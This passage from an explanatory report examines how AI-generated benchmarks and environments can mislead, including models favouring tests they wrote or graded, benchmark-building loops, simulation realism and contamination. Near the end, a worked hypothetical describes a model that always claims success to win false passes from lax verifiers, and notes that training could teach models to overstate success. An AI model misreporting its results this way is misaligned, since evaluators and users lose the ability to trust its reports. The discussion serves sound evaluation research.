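Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured this advantage, which they call self-bias. To make hard and easy tests comparable, they divide a model's accuracy on each test by the average accuracy of a group of models on that test. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on a human-written test. For example, if the group averages 60% on both tests, and a model gets 66% on its own test and 60% on the human-written one, the ratios are 1.1 and 1.0, so the self-bias is 0.1.

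Seven models each wrote and took tests in mathematics and language understanding. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time:

| What came from the tested model | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
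| The wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The answer key had the largest effect. A model that writes a wrong answer into the key tends to give the same wrong answer when it takes the test, and is marked correct. Yuan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini instead of human annotators to measure the effect of the choice of questions, so that part of the result is less certain.

One remedy for self-bias is to mix several models. The models combine their proposed topics, reword one another's questions and compare answers before setting the answer key. An algorithm then combines their tests, giving more weight to those that agree with the combined result. This method brought self-bias close to zero and raised the average correlation with human-made benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833.

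*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied translation, which has no single right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, for which models have little training data. All three models translated the texts into English. Each model then ranked the translations of the texts it had written, and on average it ranked its own first.

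Xu and colleagues then had an independent program score the translations to separate the effect of writing the test from the effect of judging it. A model still ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the other models' texts. When the model also judged the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

One likely cause of this self-bias is that the models write repetitively in languages they know poorly, and each model can handle its own repetitive text better than the other models can. Heavy repetition appeared in 22.3% of Gemini's texts. Choosing the most varied texts instead of the least varied reduced GPT-4.1's advantage from 0.30 to 0.20 ranks and removed Claude's. In a separate test with English and Korean chat prompts, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias, though GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places higher.

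Both studies concern static items, in which a model answers a question or translates a text without interacting with an environment. The same thing could happen with environments. If a generator misreads the parcel company's lateness rule, an agent built on the same model might misread it the same way and pass.

There is little evidence on whether models have an advantage in environments they wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote ClawEnvKit's tasks, but GPT-5.4 did best on them. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote AutoEnv's worlds and scored 40.7% in them, behind o3 (48.7%) and GPT-5 (46.8%). The model that writes a test therefore doesn't always score highest, but it could still have an advantage, because it might have scored even lower on a test that another model wrote.

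*WorkWorlds* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated company, checked whether a model favors its own work when grading. GPT-5.6 Sol graded its own results and those of its competitors. It agreed with human experts on 96.3% of its own results, 93.8% of Grok's and 91.3% of Claude Opus's. *WorkWorlds* treats this as a lack of self-preference, but the percentages don't show whether the mistakes were too lenient or too harsh. If GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes on Opus's results mostly came from rejecting good work, it would still have gained an advantage.

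*PADMÉ* (2026) tested how accurately models judge recorded runs. One model was 9.1 points more accurate on its own runs than on others, and another was 15.7 points less accurate. Differences in the difficulty of the runs could explain both results.

A direct test would repeat Yuan and colleagues' design with environments. Several models would each generate a set of environments, and every model would attempt all of these sets, plus one built by people.

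### AutoBenchmark: an agent that builds the whole test

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, studied a case where self-bias could run in the other direction. In their system, AutoBenchmark, an agent builds an entire benchmark and tries to make it hard for itself. The agent uses Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, and the benchmark consists of ten tasks for AI research agents. The process runs for ten rounds:

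1. The agent decides what to measure and writes the tasks, containers, reference solutions and scoring criteria. Each round continues only if the reference solutions score at least 90%.
2. Muse Spark and a weaker model, Muse Glimmer, attempt every task once.
3. Muse Spark reviews the benchmark as a judge. It considers whether the tasks measure what they should, and whether they are correct, feasible and useful, and then gives an overall verdict.
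4. The agent revises the version with the lowest Muse Spark score among those that passed the whole review.

An agent that follows this feedback could end up with tasks that exploit peculiarities of the two Muse models. To detect this, the researchers also had two outside models attempt the tasks, without showing the agent their results. NVIDIA's Nemotron attempted every version, and Claude Opus 5 attempted the final one.

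The researchers also varied how much a person directed the agent. In some runs, a person described the benchmark in one sentence. In others, a person wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material. Rebuttal Bench asks whether a scientific paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism, and Graveyard Bench tests whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed. These are the outside models' scores on the final versions:

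| Human direction | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None, agent chose the subject | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench, one sentence | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench, detailed | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench, one sentence | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench, detailed | 52 | 84.4 |

Without help, the agent built a benchmark that Opus 5 almost completely solved. With detailed direction, it built much harder ones, and Nemotron's low scores suggest that they were also hard for models other than Muse. But testing other models can't show whether a task is broken, because a broken task is hard for every model.

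On the final Rebuttal Bench, Muse Spark scored 43.5 and the weaker Muse Glimmer scored 51.2. The weaker model may have scored higher because the loop keeps the version of the benchmark on which Muse Spark did worst. With ten tasks and one attempt at each, some of Muse Spark's low score is bad luck, so the score is probably too low to compare fairly with other models' scores. Running Muse Spark again on the finished benchmark would correct for the bad luck, but the tasks might still be unusually hard for Muse Spark in particular.

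The review caught several faults that the scores alone would not have shown. In one version, the evidence files given to the solvers contained the answers. In another, a cited book chapter was actually a saved copy of a university's home page. One version of Rebuttal Bench had the lowest score so far but failed the feasibility check, so the agent went back to an earlier version.

Human advice also helped in the middle of a run. In SilentTrain Bench, agents must fix bugs that make a trained model worse without producing an error message. After five rounds, Muse Spark was still scoring above 92. The researchers then split the run into two branches, and in one of them a person told the agent building the benchmark to use jobs lasting several hours, include complete source files and grade the repaired program by its behaviour. Nemotron scored 48.8 on the final version from this branch and 83.8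 on the final version from the branch without advice.

These results support the researchers' view that people still contribute a lot to making a benchmark hard. It is less clear which contribution matters, because the detailed specification came with selected sources. Also, only one run had no human direction, and it covered a different subject. The claim that human direction improves quality as well as difficulty depends largely on Muse Spark's own reviews.

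### How realistic the worlds are

Noronha and colleagues had an LLM judge rate the tasks from AutoGym's harder configuration. The tasks scored 92.7 out of 100 for staying within their subject and tools, but only 86.0 for environment realism and 78.0 for interface realism. The researchers attribute the interface score to imitation tools, which use a separate database for each task and simpler data structures than the real product. The environment lost points because some distractors looked out of place, which might help an agent recognise them as traps.

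They don't report ratings for the expert-written tasks, so it's hard to know whether 78 is a poor score. People who build environments simplify too. In *WorkWorlds*, experts selecting files for individual tasks kept only about 1% of the simulated company's files, so an agent has much less to search through than an employee would.

Simplified services can also change what counts as a mistake. Li and colleagues examined 52 ClawEnvKit runs in which an agent made at least ten tool calls but scored below 0.4, and found no correct solution that the verifier had rejected. In 43 of the runs, the agent had used a wrong parameter name and the service had returned an error. These are real failures within the simulation, but if the real service uses different names, the score partly measures how well the agent adapts to the simulation. Li and colleagues argue that the interfaces are identical to real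 ones, yet their instructions for creating a new service ask for a simplified version with four to seven endpoints.

A simulated environment can rank models similarly to one that uses real services. *C-World* (2026) ran the same 50 tasks with real services and with a language model that made up the services' responses. The two rankings of models had a correlation of 0.883. This supports using the simulation to compare models on those tasks, though it doesn't establish that the tasks resemble real work.

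Human-made benchmarks are also an imperfect standard. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared changes in benchmark scores with changes in users' ratings of a coding agent across several kinds of work. The correlation was 0.66 when the agent switched from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, but −0.11 when it switched from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5.

### Worlds that were easier than intended

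Models scored higher on AutoEnv's reversed worlds, whose wording is deliberately misleading, than on its ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to simpler rules, and the reversed worlds' programs are indeed a little shorter, averaging 414 lines compared with 469 for the ordinary ones.

Their main evidence is that scores fell sharply when they changed what the agent saw in three ordinary worlds but kept the rules. In a grid world, they swapped the wall symbol with the open-path symbol. Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out the swap after walking through an apparent wall, but did not find the treasure within 40 steps. In a picture-completion world, they reversed the displayed colour values, and the model kept entering the wrong colour despite repeated error signals.

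So misleading displays can make a world much harder, at least for that model. This doesn't establish why the original reversed worlds had higher scores. There were only eight of them, and DeepSeek-V3.1's scores on six worlds that Zhang and colleagues list individually have a standard deviation of about 25 points. With that much variation, the gap between 8 reversed and 28 ordinary worlds would have a standard error of about 10 points, so the difference of 5.8 points could easily be chance. Retesting the models on the eight reversed worlds with ordinary wording would show how hard the worlds' rules are.

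### Whether new tasks escape contamination

Li and colleagues describe ClawEnvKit's environments as contamination-free by construction. A model can't have memorised the exact text of a task created after its training ended, but it may have learned the material the generator used to build the task.

Solvers can still rely on memory when a task's setting is new but its solution is familiar. During the development of SilentTrain Bench, the agent wrote a new task around forgetting to reset a model's gradients between training steps, a well-known programming mistake. Muse Spark solved it perfectly. The reviewer pointed out that programmers' forums already explain the mistake, so the solvers had probably memorised the fix.

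A model may also have seen a generated environment's services before. ClawEnvKit's full set has ten variants of each Claw-Eval scenario and uses services from that benchmark, so a model trained on Claw-Eval would already know the tools. Once a task is published, later models can train on it too. Generating a new set for each evaluation avoids that problem, but a model may still have practiced on other tasks from the same generator. In the RandomWorld experiment, such practice helped far more with new tasks from the same generator than with outside benchmarks.

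A builder can test models on environments from a second generator that covers the same kind of work with different services. If a model leads on the first generator's environments but not on the second's, it may have learned patterns specific to the first.

### Comparing one batch with another

Another problem is that new tasks may be easier or harder than the ones they replace. AutoGym's two configurations, for example, use the same tools and subject but differ greatly in difficulty, so a score on AutoGym tasks means little without the settings. Changing the generator's model or its repair process could also shift the difficulty.

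Several scores in Li and colleagues' tables differ by more than 2% between ClawEnvKit's full and small sets, although they report a difference of less than 2% for every model and harness. MiniMax M2.7 scored 49.4 on the full set and 44.9 on the small one, while MiniMax M2.5 scored 43.6 and 51.4. The two models' small-set results may have been swapped, since switching them back would bring both differences down to 2 points or less. But GPT-5.4's scores would still differ by 2.3 points, and the NanoClaw harness's by 4.1. GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5-nano also shrinks from 3.9 points on the full set to 0.8 on the small one.

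The simplest way to compare models is to run them all on the same batch. If that isn't possible, a builder can run some of the same models on both batches. Suppose model A scores 60% on a batch from March and model B scores 66% on one from June. If an older model, C, scored 50% on the March batch and 58% on the June batch, the June batch is probably easier, and B's lead over A may not be real. Using several older models would be better than using one, because C might happen to be good at the June tasks.

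Two tests can also agree on one kind of comparison but not on another. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared generated and human-written questions for systems that look up documents before answering. The two sets mostly agreed on which lookup settings worked best, but not on which language models did. The questions were static, but the same problem could arise with generated environments. For example, a generated office might reliably show which harness is better but still rank the models wrongly.

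### What training gains show about measurement

Models trained in the worlds of Agent World Model and WildAWM improved on outside benchmarks, so the generated worlds must exercise some skills that are useful elsewhere. This is encouraging, but it's only indirect evidence that scores on tests in such worlds are accurate.

Training can tolerate faults that would spoil a benchmark, as with WildAWM's impossible tasks. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports that environment errors stayed at around 4% during training and that the models still improved.

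In a benchmark, false passes can change the ranking. Suppose a test has 80 sound tasks and 20 whose verifiers accept any confident report. Model A solves 50 of the sound tasks and gets 5 false passes, because it usually reports its failures. Model B solves 45 but always reports success, so it gets all 20 false passes. B scores 65% and A scores 55%, although A solved more tasks. Training on these 100 tasks might still improve a model's skills, even if it also taught the model to overstate its success.

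A set of very hard tasks might be good for comparing the best models but useless for training a weak one, which would never succeed and so never receive a reward.

Running many models from different companies on both the generated environments and an independent set of real jobs would give more direct evidence. If the models that do better in the generated environments also complete more of the real work, the scores are useful for choosing between models. If a model's score is also close to its success rate on the real jobs, builders could use it to estimate how often an agent will succeed.
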